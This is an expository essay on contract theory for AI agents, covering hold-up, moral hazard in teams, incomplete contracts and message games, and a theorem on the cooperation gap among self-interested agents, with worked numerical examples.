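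In an experiment with 960 participants, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested the question in their title, *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* One side could make an investment that directly benefited the other, which is the hard case for a fixed-price contract. In an earlier version of the study, with 490 participants, pairs had no contract, a fixed-price contract, an option contract, or an option contract they could renegotiate. According to standard theory, a contract is useless here if the parties can renegotiate it, but option contracts created significantly stronger incentives to invest than no contract did.

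Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the participants treated the contract as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. People who have agreed on a price of 5 come to see 5 as fair. If the buyer then offers 3, the seller feels cheated and may refuse out of resentment. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that this effect survives when the parties can make informal agreements and revise their contract. This result is hopeful for people but less so for AI agents that care only about their owners' profits, since such an agent would take the 3 if it had no better alternative.

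### Effort that disappears into a team's output

Hold-up can occur even if both parties see everything. When effort is hidden, value can go to waste even without later bargaining. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) is about people who produce something together when only their total output is observable.

Suppose two agents write a program, and each unit of effort adds 4 to its value. An agent that puts in *a* units bears a cost of *a*², so its marginal cost is 2*a*. In the first best, each agent works until its marginal cost equals 4, which happens at 2 units. The program is then worth 16, the effort costs 8 in total, and welfare is 8. But if the agents share the program's value equally, each receives only 2 of every 4 it adds, so it stops at 1 unit. The program is then worth 8, the effort costs 2 in total, and welfare is 6. The loss is much larger in bigger teams. With ten agents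 and equal shares, welfare is 7.6 instead of 40.

Holmström proved that no rule for dividing a team's output among its members can lead all of them to choose the efficient amount of effort. *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes by Border, gives a short derivation. Each member's pay can depend only on the value of the output, since nothing else is observable. The payments must always add up to that value, a condition known as budget balance, so if output rises by 1, total pay must also rise by 1. But each member bears the whole cost of its own effort, so it will choose the efficient amount only if its own pay rises by 1 when output rises by 1. In a team of *n* members, total pay would then have to rise by *n*, which budget balance rules out for any team of two or more.

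This version of the argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, but allowing sudden jumps in pay does not help. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slacks off just enough to lower output by a small amount *e* saves effort worth about *e*. To deter every member from slacking, the sharing rule must make each of the *n* members lose about *e* when output falls by *e*, for a combined loss of about *n* times *e*. But if the rule still pays out all the remaining output, the members' combined loss can only be *e*.

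An outsider can solve the problem by breaking the budget. Each of the two agents pays the outsider 8 at the start. The outsider takes the finished program and pays each agent the program's full value. Each agent now earns 4 for every unit of effort, so it puts in 2 units. The outsider collects 16 in fees and a program worth 16, and pays out 32, so it breaks even. Each agent is left with 16 − 8 − 4 = 4, and welfare is 8 again.

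The outsider now has a reason to want the project to fail, because it pays out 2 less for every 1 the program loses in value. It could secretly offer one agent 5 to do nothing. That agent would have 5 instead of 4, the outsider would profit by 3, and the agent that kept working would lose 4. The contract must somehow prevent such side deals.

Another scheme sets a target. If the program is worth at least 16, the agents share it, and otherwise the outsider takes everything. An agent that expects the other to do its part will do its own, because slacking would cost it its 8. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, since reaching the target alone would cost 16. Luck also weakens the incentive. If chance affects the result, a little slacking makes failure only slightly more likely, and the agents may need to face a larger penalty. (In Huang and colleagues' theorem about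 AI agents, penalties have an upper limit.)

The agents can't easily replace the outsider by agreeing to destroy the program if it falls short, because when the time came they would both rather drop that agreement and share what they had. Somebody else must have a claim to the output. Holmström concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among those who do the work.

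Rasmusen (1987) found an exception for people who dislike risk. A team could respond to poor output by fining one member at random and giving the money to the others, which keeps the budget balanced. Someone who dislikes risk enough will work to avoid this lottery. But because members lose nothing from it on average, it would not deter those who care only about expected earnings, including AI agents that simply maximise expected profit.

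Holmström later tied the outsider's role to ownership. In *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999), he compares a firm to an island whose chief executive controls the assets and can therefore set everyone's terms of work. This power lets the executive correct incentives that separate contracts would leave distorted, but the executive can also abuse it. Holmström sees people's right to leave as a check on that abuse, which is one reason not to put all trade under a single firm.

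## Does a complex environment make contracts useless?

In Grossman and Hart's model, firms can agree in advance only on who owns what. The usual defence of this assumption is that the future is too complicated for anyone to describe today the product that will turn out to be the right one. In the late 1990s, several economists asked whether complexity has this effect and reached opposite conclusions.

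### One right module out of many

Suppose firm B will need one of n possible new software modules next year, but neither firm knows yet which one. The module B needs will be worth 22 to B and will cost firm A 12 to build, or 6 if A first spends 4 on better tools. Each of the other modules would cost A between 10 and 20 to build and be worth exactly that cost to B, so the firms would gain nothing by trading it. Next year both firms will see which module B needs, but they won't be able to prove it to a court.

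The tools are worth buying, because they cost 4 and save 6. If the firms sign nothing now and split the gains from trade evenly next year, A keeps only 3 of the 6 and doesn't buy them, which is the hold-up problem again. A fixed-price contract for the right module would let A keep the whole saving, but the firms would have to guess which module to name. They guess right with probability 1/n. If they guess wrong, they renegotiate next year, switch to the right module and split the gain, so A again keeps 3. A's expected return on the tools is therefore

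6 × 1/n + 3 × (1 − 1/n) = 3 + 3/n.

With two possible modules, the return is 4.5 and A invests. With three, it is 4, which only just covers the cost. With a hundred, it is 3.03, hardly more than the return with no contract.

Naming one module is a crude contract, but Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, proved that even the best possible contract ends up no better. In his model, only one of n future trades will prove efficient, and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. They can make the terms depend on messages they send later, once they know more. As n grows, the outcome under any such contract approaches what the parties would get by waiting to contract until they know what they need. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, built a model with the same aim, partly in reply to criticism from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole.

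### Asking the parties afterwards

That criticism explains why parties would put messages into a contract. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) generalize Tirole's idea of a contract based on value alone into a method where the parties contract on payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

In the module example, the firms could agree that A will describe a module next year, and that B will either accept it and pay 21 or reject it and pay nothing. B accepts only the module it needs, since no other is worth more than 20. A therefore describes that module and keeps the whole saving from its tools. The contract works for any number of modules, and nobody has to describe them in advance. The firms can divide the gains however they like with a payment on signing.

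This is harder if A's investment changes what the software is worth to B, because the firms then don't know what price to write down. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a game for such cases. In a version with a single investment, the software is worth 10 to B, or 16 if A has spent 4 improving it, and A has no other costs. Both firms learn the value, but a court can't. The contract sets the price at 7 less than the value B reports. If B is honest, it pays 3 for the ordinary version and 9 for the improved one. A then receives 6 more if it invests 4, and B gains 7 either way.

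B would like to report 10 when the true value is 16, and pay only 3. The contract therefore lets A challenge the report:

1. B immediately pays A a fine of 20.
2. B chooses between buying the software for 13 and going without it.
3. If the choice contradicts B's report, the challenge has succeeded and the game ends. If the choice fits the report, the challenge has failed and A must pay 40 to an outsider.

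If B lied, it will buy, because it gains 3 by paying 13 for something worth 16. B would not pay 13 for something worth 10, so buying shows that its report of 10 was a lie. B ends up with 3 − 20 = −17, whereas it would have gained 7 by telling the truth. If the report was true, B declines to buy and A loses 20 overall. A therefore challenges only lies. B expects this and tells the truth, so in equilibrium neither firm pays a fine.

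In Maskin's full version each firm can invest for the other's benefit, and the price is

p = v + c + k,

where v is the reported value to B, c is A's reported cost and k is a constant. After paying its cost, A is left with v + k, so it keeps everything it adds to B's value. B is left with −c − k, so it keeps everything it saves A.

Maskin and Tirole generalise this. In their main procedure, one party lists the actions that have turned out to be possible, says what each would be worth to both parties, and gives a key that matches the values to the actions. The other party can challenge any of these claims. To reduce this work, the parties can add a first round in which one of them proposes a single action and the other can accept it. In equilibrium, they only ever need to describe that one action. The court must be able to check whether a proposed action is feasible, but it needn't know what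 the action is worth.

Their irrelevance theorem shows that, under certain conditions, parties lose nothing by being unable to describe the future, as long as they can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. They may still miss the first best for other reasons, such as hidden effort. The theorem matters for AI agents because a contract may be able to use the agents' reports to distinguish states that its enforcer cannot tell apart.

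### What renegotiation does to these games

Maskin and Tirole concede that renegotiation can stop their games from working. The simple offer of a module at 21 fails just as the option contract in the previous section did. B gains more by rejecting the offer and bargaining, so A's return on the tools falls back to 3.

The challenge game fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the software is worth 16, B has reported 10 and A has challenged. B should now buy at 13, which would expose its lie. But if B declines, A owes an outsider 40, and both firms would rather keep that money. If they split everything evenly, A pays B 20 instead of paying the outsider, and they still trade the software, for a gain of 8 each. The 20 covers B's fine, so B ends up with 8, more than the 7 it would get from honesty.

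A can use the same tactic against an honest report of 10. It challenges the report, the firms agree to cancel the penalty, and each ends up with 5. A gets 8 if it has invested and 5 if it hasn't, so its return on investing is 3, the same as without the fines and challenges.

Could a better game escape this? The module example shows why the answer becomes no as the number of modules grows. Whatever game the firms play, they always renegotiate to the right module, so their combined gain S is 10 without the tools and 16 with them. The contract can only shift money between them. Suppose the game leaves A obliged to deliver some module at a price p. The module is worth v to B and costs A an amount c. If the firms stopped there, A would get p − c. But they switch to the right module and split the gain from switching, so A ends up with

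p − c + ½[S − (v − c)] = ½S + p − ½(v + c).

A would get ½S without a contract, so the contract can strengthen A's incentive only through the price and through v + c, the sum of the module's value and cost.

Buying the tools lowers this sum for the right module from 22 + 12 = 34 to 22 + 6 = 28. The other modules' sums, which lie between 20 and 40, don't change. Suppose those sums are evenly spaced and all n modules are ranked by sum. When the right module drops from 34 to 28, each module it passes moves up one place, so the sum at any given rank changes by at most one step, or 20/(n − 2).

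Suppose also that the modules' names say nothing in advance about their ranks. The firms then face almost the same game whether or not A has invested. For any pair of messages, A's payoff beyond ½S changes by at most half a step, or 10/(n − 2). Because one firm's gain is the other's loss, the game has a definite value to A, and that value can't change by more than the payoffs do. A's return on the tools is therefore at most

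3 + 10/(n − 2).

With 12 modules, the limit is 4, which equals the cost of the tools. With 13 or more, no contract will get A to invest.

The firms' ignorance matters more here than the number of modules. Even with a hundred modules, if the firms were 80% sure which one B would need, a contract naming that module would give A an expected return of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, and A would invest. Segal also extends the result to a broader class of environments where trades are costly to describe both before and after the parties know what they need.

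### Threats that hurt both sides

Suppose instead that B may order any module for 15. This looks like a good contract. B should order the module it needs, which is worth 22, because no other is worth more than 20. A would then earn 3 without the tools and 9 with them, so it would buy them.

According to the formula, this contract fails because B can threaten to order the most elaborate module, which would cost A 20 to build. A would lose 5 on that order and B would gain 5. From those payoffs, the firms renegotiate to the right module and split the gain, which is 10 without the tools and 16 with them. A ends up with 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it doesn't buy the tools.

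But A may have no reason to take the threat seriously. If A refused to bargain, B would have to choose between a module worth 20 and one worth 22 at the same price. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, Lyon and Rasmusen (2001) argue that Hart and Moore implicitly allow this kind of extortion, in which one party demands money by threatening to do something that hurts them both. They show that without that assumption, a simple option for the buyer reaches the first best even in very complex environments.

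Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, reaches a similar conclusion by modelling renegotiation as bargaining that can go on indefinitely. Evans's contract lets one party set the terms of trade and gives the other a permanent option to trade on those terms. The bargaining can then end in several ways, so the parties can punish a firm that didn't invest by settling on an outcome that is worse for it. Evans shows that an efficient equilibrium generally exists, but the parties might still end up in an inefficient one.

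Both replies accept that complexity and renegotiation are real. They dispute what happens when talks break down, and Segal's and Hart and Moore's results depend heavily on this. I think it is a mistake to describe the impossibility result as being about complexity alone, because the same hundred modules can be harmless or ruinous depending on which threats each party can make.

### Can the parties rule out renegotiation?

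It is odd for perfectly rational parties to let renegotiation spoil a contract when they could forbid it. Maskin and Tirole point out that people already create irrevocable trusts. The common objection is that a court acts only when somebody sues, so nobody stops two parties who both want to cancel their contract. Maskin and Tirole answer that the parties could register the contract publicly and have an arbitrator run the game. They could also add a clause letting either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract, which would give each a reason to betray any secret deal.

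Oliver Hart suggested that the parties could get around such a clause by trading through a middleman, since their agreements with the middleman would be first contracts, not second ones. Maskin and Tirole reply that the original contract could ban those agreements too. The ban would apply only after someone had departed from the agreed play, so it wouldn't block legitimate business. They don't claim that any of this is common. They write that renegotiation is pervasive and that economists lack a rational theory of why.

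AI agents might make such commitments more easily than people do. Their contract could run on a program that holds both firms' deposits and accepts no amendments. But the firms could still pay each other outside the program, so they would also need something like the penalty for second contracts.

If the parties can't prevent renegotiation, the contract can rely on one party's dislike of risk instead. Maskin replaces the 40 paid to an outsider with a gamble between the two parties. Suppose that after a failed challenge A tosses a coin, pays B 1,000 on heads and receives 1,000 from B on tails. The average net payment is zero, so a B that doesn't mind risk gains nothing by making a justified challenge fail. But an A that dislikes risk can find the toss as bad as a fine of 40, and if it isn't bad enough, the parties can raise the stakes.

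The firms might agree to cancel the toss before B makes its choice. If the challenge is justified, A will refuse, because the toss gives B no reason to cheat and a replacement might give it one. If the challenge is unjustified, A will want to cancel, but B will demand a share of A's gain from escaping the risk. If the stakes are high enough, having to give up that share deters A from making an unjustified challenge. Hart again found a loophole, since A could insure itself against the toss with somebody who didn't mind the risk. To prevent this, Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties keep the details of the randomising program to themselves.

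With these gambles, parties who dislike risk even slightly can reach the same result as if renegotiation were impossible, given some further conditions and no limit on payments. Maskin therefore argues that Segal's and Hart and Moore's results depend critically on the parties being indifferent to risk. The gambles work better for contracts between cautious people than between AI agents because, like Rasmusen's random fines, the coin toss doesn't deter an agent that only maximises expected profit. Payments are also limited to what the agent or its owner can afford.

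### Doubt and anger

In the challenge game, A knows what the software is worth to B, B knows that A knows, and so on. The game can fail if there is even a very small doubt about this. Suppose B learns the value from its own tests, which are occasionally wrong, and believes that A's tests are wrong even less often. B's tests show a value of 16, but B reports 10 and expects no challenge.

If A does challenge, B is surprised and may conclude that A's tests showed 10 and its own were wrong. B then refuses to pay 13, and A's challenge fails even though B lied. A foresees this and doesn't challenge, so B can report 10 every time and pay 3. A then earns nothing by improving the software. This is worse for A than having no contract, which would at least give it a return of 3. The problem can arise even if B's tests are wrong only once in a million cases, as long as A's are wrong much less often.

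The firms won't necessarily end up in this equilibrium. If B reads the challenge as a sign that A has caught it lying, it buys at 13 and the threat works. But the contract can't determine how B interprets a move B never expected.

The game also makes it unusually cheap for an angry buyer to hurt its partner. After a justified challenge, B gains only 3 by buying at 13. If B refuses out of spite, it gives up that 3, while A loses the price of 13 and must pay 40, a total loss of 53. People who resent unfair treatment, as Hoppe and Schmitz's participants seemed to, might well refuse, but an agent that cares only about profit would buy.

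### What nobody can report afterwards

A message game can reveal only facts that still affect what someone wants. B's choice at 13 reveals the software's value because a buyer that values it at 16 chooses differently from one that values it at 10. Many facts that would be useful in a contract no longer affect anyone's choices by the time the parties could report them.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a worker who makes a widget that may be of high or low quality. Hard work makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the widget always comes out blue if the worker works hard and red if not. If the parties had thought of this beforehand, they could have agreed to pay only for blue widgets, and a worker who worked hard would have faced no risk. If they didn't think of it, they can't recover the information with a game, because nobody cares about the colour itself.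 They have to tie pay to quality, so a worker who works hard may still lose money through bad luck.

The same problem affects contracts that reward performance. A company's profit may be good evidence of how hard its manager worked, but once the profit is known, it may not affect what either side prefers, so the parties must describe it in advance. Maskin and Tirole stress that their theorem can fail in such cases, though they add that nearly all the incomplete-contract models they know of meet its conditions.

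In the first section's example of careless code, a message game could therefore use the other firm's knowledge of the faults, since the faults affect what that firm would pay for the code. The game couldn't recover a forgotten clue in the logs that showed only how hard the agent had tried.

### When no finite rule will do

Even if the parties understand the future perfectly, their contract is also limited to rules they can write down. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, model this limit by requiring a contract to be an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for getting from a description of the state to an outcome. This requirement alone doesn't make contracts incomplete; the parties' method of choosing a contract must be similarly restricted.

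Finite rules can come close to an ideal contract that is infinitely long. For example, suppose the right payment, somewhere between 0 and 1,000, depends on an endless list of yes-or-no questions. A yes to the first adds 500, a yes to the second adds 250, a yes to the third adds 125, and so on. If the contract stops after ten questions, the payment is never off by more than 1,000/1,024, or slightly less than 1.

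In other cases, facts further down the list matter just as much as those at the top. Suppose there are 100 facts, each independently as likely to be true as false. Two partners want to share a loss that falls on one of them if an odd number of the facts are true, and on the other if the number is even. A court that has checked 99 facts still has no idea who suffered the loss, so a contract limited to 99 facts is worthless.

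*Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2006) constructs events for which every finite description leaves out something that matters. The parties know how likely these events are and what they would lead to, but can't put them into words. In an example where two people want to insure each other and this kind of event is the only uncertainty, they can do no better with a finite contract than with none. A message game may not help either, since both people may want more money after a loss. The result requires an unusual kind of probability, which adds up over finitely many events but not over infinitely many. It proves that such cases are conceivable, but is only weak evidence that firms often meet them.

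Cost is a more ordinary reason to stop early. *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2000) still requires contracts to be algorithms, but also makes complex contracts more costly. Under a broad class of complexity measures, the parties then choose incomplete contracts. In the example with the endless list, the ninth question cuts the largest possible error by about 2 and the tenth by slightly less than 1. If each question costs 1 to write and check, and an error costs the parties its full amount, they stop at nine. If an AI system cut the cost of each question to 0.1, they would stop at thirteen.

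## What does the inefficiency theorem for AI agents say, and how is it proved?

If two firms stop writing their contract after nine questions, the same rule will apply in some circumstances that call for different ones. Huang and colleagues take such a contract as given and ask how well self-interested agents can do under it. Their model doesn't depend on why the contract is coarse. The parties may lack proof, time or a finite description, or they may have left a term vague on purpose to keep some discretion, a possibility taken from Bernheim and Whinston.

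### States, cells and a library that may be broken

In the model, a finite number of agents each choose from a finite list of actions. Chance picks one of finitely many states, and everyone knows how likely each state is. Agent i's payoff, uᵢ(a, ω), depends on the state ω and on the action profile a, which lists what every agent does. The theorem needs three more symbols:

- W(a, ω) is welfare.
- W*(ω) is first-best welfare, the highest that any profile reaches in state ω.
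- A*(ω) is the set of first-best profiles, the ones that reach W*(ω).

The contract's language is a partition of the states into groups called cells, with each state in exactly one cell. The enforcer learns only which cell contains the true state. A mechanism may use any rules, as long as they are the same for every state in a cell. (In the paper's main text, the whole game must be the same throughout a cell, but in the appendix only the payments must be, so the agents' own payoffs can still differ between states, as they do in the example below.) The agents do know the state, and Huang and colleagues work out the equilibria separately for each state.

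In the software library example from the first section, suppose the library is sound with probability 0.9 and broken with probability 0.1. Only agent A has a choice, which is whether to write features or replace the library. If the library is broken and A keeps writing features, the damage falls on firm B's customers. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

| | Library sound | Library broken |
|---|---|---|
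| A writes features | 12, 12 | 12, 0 |
| A replaces the library | 8, 12 | 5, 15 |

If the library is sound, writing is first best because it yields welfare of 24, while replacing yields 20. If the library is broken, replacing is first best because it still yields 20, while writing yields only 12. If the contract can't distinguish the two states, they form an incontractible cell, meaning that no single profile is first best in every state of the cell.

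An incontractible cell does not always cause a loss. If replacing a broken library earned firm A 14 instead of 5, perhaps because its own customers were also at risk, A would replace the library when it was broken and write features when it was sound. The firms would then lose nothing by leaving libraries out of the contract.

With the payoffs in the table, A always writes, because 12 is more than 8 or 5. Suppose the contract pays A an amount t for replacing the library. A replaces a broken library only if t is at least 7. But if t is more than 4, A also replaces a sound one, because 8 + t is then more than 12. So no payment leads A to the right choice in both states. Banning one of the two actions doesn't help either, because the ban would apply in both states. Huang and colleagues describe the general difficulty as needing the agent's preference to flip between the states while the mechanism's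 contribution stays fixed.

In this example, payments depend only on what A does. If B could order a replacement for 8, it would do so only when the library was broken, so the order would reveal the state. The theorem's assumptions determine whether it can exclude contracts that also base payments on what B does.

### The property behind the theorem

Huang and colleagues give the name strict incontractibility, or Property 5, to what went wrong in the library example. Let NE(M, ω) be the set of Nash equilibria in state ω under mechanism M. The mechanism has Property 5 if there is a set of states, with positive probability, in which

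A*(ω) ∩ NE(M, ω) = ∅.

No first-best profile is an equilibrium in those states, which can differ from one mechanism to another. For example, a payment of 3 for replacing the library fails when the library is broken, and a payment of 8 fails when it is sound.

The theorem assumes that every available mechanism has this property. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything that matters, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

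### The cooperation gap

The cooperation gap measures what a mechanism leaves unachieved, on average over the states:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)].

Here E is the probability-weighted average over states, and W̄(M, ω) is the welfare of the best equilibrium in state ω. In the library example with no payment, A's mistake lowers welfare by 8 and happens a tenth of the time, so the gap is 0.8. A payment between 4 and 7 makes A choose wrongly in both states, and the gap rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. With a payment above 7, A errs only when the library is sound, but the gap is still 3.6, so the best of these contracts is the one with no payment.

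This measure favors the mechanism in two ways. If a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, the gap is measured at the good one. The measure also counts only the original payoffs, so a fine paid to an outsider does not count as a loss.

Computer scientists already had two measures of how much self-interest reduces welfare. The price of anarchy compares the first best with a game's worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares the first best with its best equilibrium. Both measures take the game as given. Huang and colleagues instead let a designer rewrite the game in any way the contract's language permits, then ask how good the rewritten game's best equilibrium can be.

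### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 6 says that if every available mechanism has Property 5, then Δ(M) > 0 for all of them. The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick any available mechanism M. By Property 5, there is a set of states, with positive probability, in which no first-best profile is an equilibrium.
2. In each of those states, every equilibrium is a profile that falls short of the first best. This includes the best equilibrium, so W̄(M, ω) is less than W*(ω).
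3. In all other states, the difference between W*(ω) and W̄(M, ω) is zero or more, because no profile can beat the first best.
4. The gap is therefore an average of numbers that are never negative and are positive with positive probability. Such an average is positive.

These steps do not use the partition, which matters earlier, for the question of whether the mechanisms have Property 5. The theorem can be no more convincing than the answer to that question.

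Short summaries tend to omit this condition. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which simulates a marketplace of AI agents, reports the result as a proof that under incomplete contracts "no mechanism can eliminate" the gap. The firm that earns 14 by replacing its broken library is a counterexample, because its contract is incomplete and the gap is zero. Huang and colleagues wrote in their May preprint that no "realistic" mechanism could remove the loss, then changed "realistic" to "common" in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference.

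### A floor under the loss

Theorem 6 leaves one way out. There are infinitely many possible fines and bonuses, so a clever designer might find a series of mechanisms with gaps of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Each gap would be positive, but the designer could get as close to the first best as anyone wanted. Corollary 7 rules this out by putting the same positive floor under every gap:

Δ(M) ≥ p_min × γ.

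The first factor, p_min, is the probability of the least likely state. The second, γ, is the smallest welfare loss that any wrong profile causes in any state. Both are positive because there are finitely many states and actions, so each factor is the smallest of finitely many positive numbers. With infinitely many, the numbers could get arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof of the corollary starts from Property 5, which guarantees that any mechanism fails in at least one state. The best equilibrium in that state is a wrong profile, so it loses at least γ. The state occurs with probability at least p_min, so it contributes at least p_min × γ to the average loss. The other states can't reduce this because their losses are never negative. Huang and colleagues mention that different team members had proved the main theorem in different ways at the same time, and that this bound is enough to establish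 it.

In the library example, p_min is 0.1 and γ is 4, so the floor is 0.4. The smallest gap under any of the payments was 0.8. The floor is conservative because it multiplies the smallest probability by the smallest loss, even when they belong to different states. Here the unlikely state has the larger loss. With thousands of states, some of them very rare, the floor could be so close to zero that it would be little help in estimating the actual loss.

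The proof treats an equilibrium as a single profile in which no agent randomises, and it assumes that every mechanism has at least one such equilibrium. Two agents who randomise might sometimes reach the first best, so their average loss could be smaller than γ.

### Temptations larger than the penalty

Property 5 is an assumption about mechanisms in general, so Huang and colleagues prove two lemmas that derive it from more concrete conditions. Both concern strict social dilemmas, in which each agent's actions divide into cooperative and defective ones. In these dilemmas, switching from a defective action to a cooperative one always raises welfare, everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the others do.

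One lemma applies when penalties are limited in size. Agent i's temptation, Tᵢ, is what it gains by defecting when everyone else plays their part in the first best. Let Bᵢ be the most that fines and bonuses together can add to agent i's reward for cooperating compared with defecting, under any permitted mechanism. If Tᵢ is greater than Bᵢ, the agent still gains at least Tᵢ − Bᵢ by defecting, so the first-best profile is not an equilibrium. Property 5 follows if, in a set of states with positive probability, some agent faces a temptation this large at every first-best profile.

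In the software dilemma from the first section, the temptation is 6, so a fine of 8 is enough to deter free-riding. But if an agent has put down a deposit of 5 and nobody else is liable for the agent, the most it can lose is 5. It earns 18 − 5 = 13 by free-riding and 12 by contributing, so it free-rides.

Huang and colleagues trace this condition to Holmström's work on teams. The earlier scheme paid two agents only if their program met a target. Efficient effort cost each agent 4, so capping each agent's payment at 3 would leave both idle.

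A higher cap or a larger deposit cures this problem. The other lemma describes one that no amount of money can cure.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Suppose the enforcer sees only a record, z(a, ω), of the facts that someone can prove about the actions and the state. If two situations leave the same record, each agent's payment must be the same in both. The lemma applies when, at each first-best profile, some agent can defect without changing the record.

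The proof is one comparison. Let the agent's payment under the contract be τ when it cooperates. Because the record is the same, the payment is also τ when it defects. The agent therefore compares

uᵢ(defect) + τ with uᵢ(cooperate) + τ,

and τ cancels out. In a strict social dilemma, uᵢ(defect) is the larger of the two, so the agent defects. It makes no difference whether τ is 8 or 8 million.

The idea of a record comes from economic models of evidence, such as the one in Bull and Watson's *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (2004). In that model, a court sees only the documents that the parties choose to submit. A cancelled cheque exists if a debtor has paid, but not otherwise. A friend may be willing to testify that the debtor paid whether or not it's true, so the testimony proves nothing. Bull and Watson call a document hard evidence if it exists in some states but not in others. If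 the parties have the same documents in two states, and the court can only move money between the parties, they face the same zero-sum contest in both states. That contest has a single value, so the payments must be the same in both states.

Who holds the document also matters. Suppose careful work produces a log of completed tests. The contract can pay less to an agent that fails to submit the log, and a careful agent will submit it. But if the only hard evidence is an error log that careless work produces, and only the careless agent holds it, a penalty for submitting it won't work because the agent will withhold it. Only the first log is useful for deterring carelessness, even though both distinguish careful work from careless work. Bull and Watson point out that economists who describe verifiability simply as a partition can therefore overstate what contracts achieve. By the same reasoning,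 the partition in Theorem 6 if anything overstates what contracts of this type can achieve.

### The hidden-effort game

To study hidden effort, Huang and colleagues take an ordinary two-by-two dilemma and let each agent also choose between high and low effort. They define the new payoffs by formulas, which the example below illustrates with numbers that do not come from the paper.

The starting point is the software dilemma, where an agent's payoff in the usual notation is R = 12 if both contribute, S = −6 if only it does, T = 18 if only the other does, and P = 0 if neither does. The formulas subtract multiples of an effort cost,

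ε = (R − P)/6 = 2,

and, from an agent that works hard while its partner contributes carelessly, a further

η = ε/2 = 1.

This gives the following game, with the row agent's payoff first. "C" means contribute, "D" means free-ride, and the second word is the effort level.

| | C, high | C, low | D, high | D, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, high | 10, 10 | 7, 12 | −8, 16 | −8, 14 |
| C, low | 12, 7 | 6, 6 | −12, 16 | −12, 14 |
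| D, high | 16, −8 | 16, −12 | −2, −2 | 0, −4 |
| D, low | 14, −8 | 14, −12 | −4, 0 | −6, −6 |

If both agents contribute with high effort, each gets 10 after 2 is deducted for the effort. If one slacks, it avoids the deduction and gets 12, while its partner's payoff drops to 7. If both slack, each gets 6, halfway between the original dilemma's payoffs of 12 for mutual contribution and 0 for mutual free-riding. Huang and colleagues think of high-effort defection as active aggression, which beats an opponent that puts in little effort.

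Without a contract, each agent does best by defecting with high effort, whatever the other agent does. For example, against a high-effort contributor, this earns 16, while the alternatives earn 14, 12 and 10. Both agents therefore choose it and get −2 each. Total welfare is −4, compared with 20 in the first best, so the gap is 24. Huang and colleagues prove that in this family of games the gap without a contract is always 2(R − P), whatever the effort cost.

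With a contract that enforces contributing but can't depend on effort, only the four payoff pairs in the upper left corner of the table remain. In the paper's experiments, the enforcing program can replace "free-ride" with "contribute" but leaves the agent's chosen effort level unchanged. At (10, 10), either agent can raise its payoff to 12 by slacking, without changing the record of who contributed. So (10, 10) is not an equilibrium, and no fine or bonus based on that record can make it one.

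The lemma about evidence, as Huang and colleagues state it, does not cover this case. It requires an agent that can defect unseen. In this game the enforcer sees every defection and misses only a switch from high-effort to low-effort contributing, both of which count as cooperative actions. The lemma is easily repaired by assuming instead that at every first-best profile, some agent has another action, cooperative or not, that earns it more and leaves the record unchanged. The payment τ then cancels out as before, so no first-best profile can be an equilibrium. The repaired lemma also applies to games that aren't social dilemmas.

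Bull and Watson derive an equally broad condition by treating the action profile itself as the state. Each cell then contains the profiles that leave the same evidence. A profile can be an equilibrium under balanced payments only if, among other conditions, the agents' largest gains from deviating within its cell add up to no more than zero. Since an agent can always gain zero by not deviating, this means no agent can gain by deviating within the cell. In the hidden-effort game, each agent can gain 2 this way, so the total of 4 violates the condition. The condition also covers deviations that change the evidence without revealing who deviated. Balanced payments can't deter these by punishing everyone at once, which is the difficulty Holmström found in teams.

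This way of drawing the cells also explains why the theorem applies to the hidden-effort game. The game has only one state, and both agents working hard is first best in it, so by the formal definition it has no incontractible cell. But the contract groups together actions that it would need to separate, so the game has Property 5 and the theorem applies.

### One point lost out of twenty

With contributing enforced, the game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent works hard and the other slacks, giving a total welfare of 19. The slacker gets 12 and would get 10 by working, while the worker gets 7 and would get 6 by slacking, so neither gains by switching.

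No contract that ignores effort can lead to a better equilibrium of this kind, because the only profile in the table with welfare above 19 is the first best, which the repaired lemma rules out. The gap is therefore 20 − 19 = 1. Corollary 7 also gives a lower bound of 1, because the single state has probability 1 and the smallest loss from a wrong profile is 1. The bound is therefore exact here, though it was too low for the library.

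Enforcement also has to be stronger than in the original dilemma, where effort didn't matter and a fine of 8 for free-riding was enough. Here the agent that earns 7 by working hard could instead free-ride on its careless partner, collect 16 and pay the fine, keeping 8. With this fine, the game has no equilibrium unless the agents randomise, although the theorem assumes that one always exists. A fine above 9 restores the two equilibria.

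The agents may also have trouble agreeing on who gets to slack. If they are identical and can't coordinate, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each works hard with probability 1/3. Working then earns 10 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 8, and slacking earns 12 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 = 8, so neither agent can do better. Welfare is 16, a loss of 4 instead of the 1 lost when exactly one agent works. A contract can help them avoid this by naming one agent as the worker and having the other's firm pay the worker's firm 2.5 on signing. Each firm then gets 9.5. The enforcer doesn't need to check effort, because neither agent gains by changing its effort if the other doesn't.

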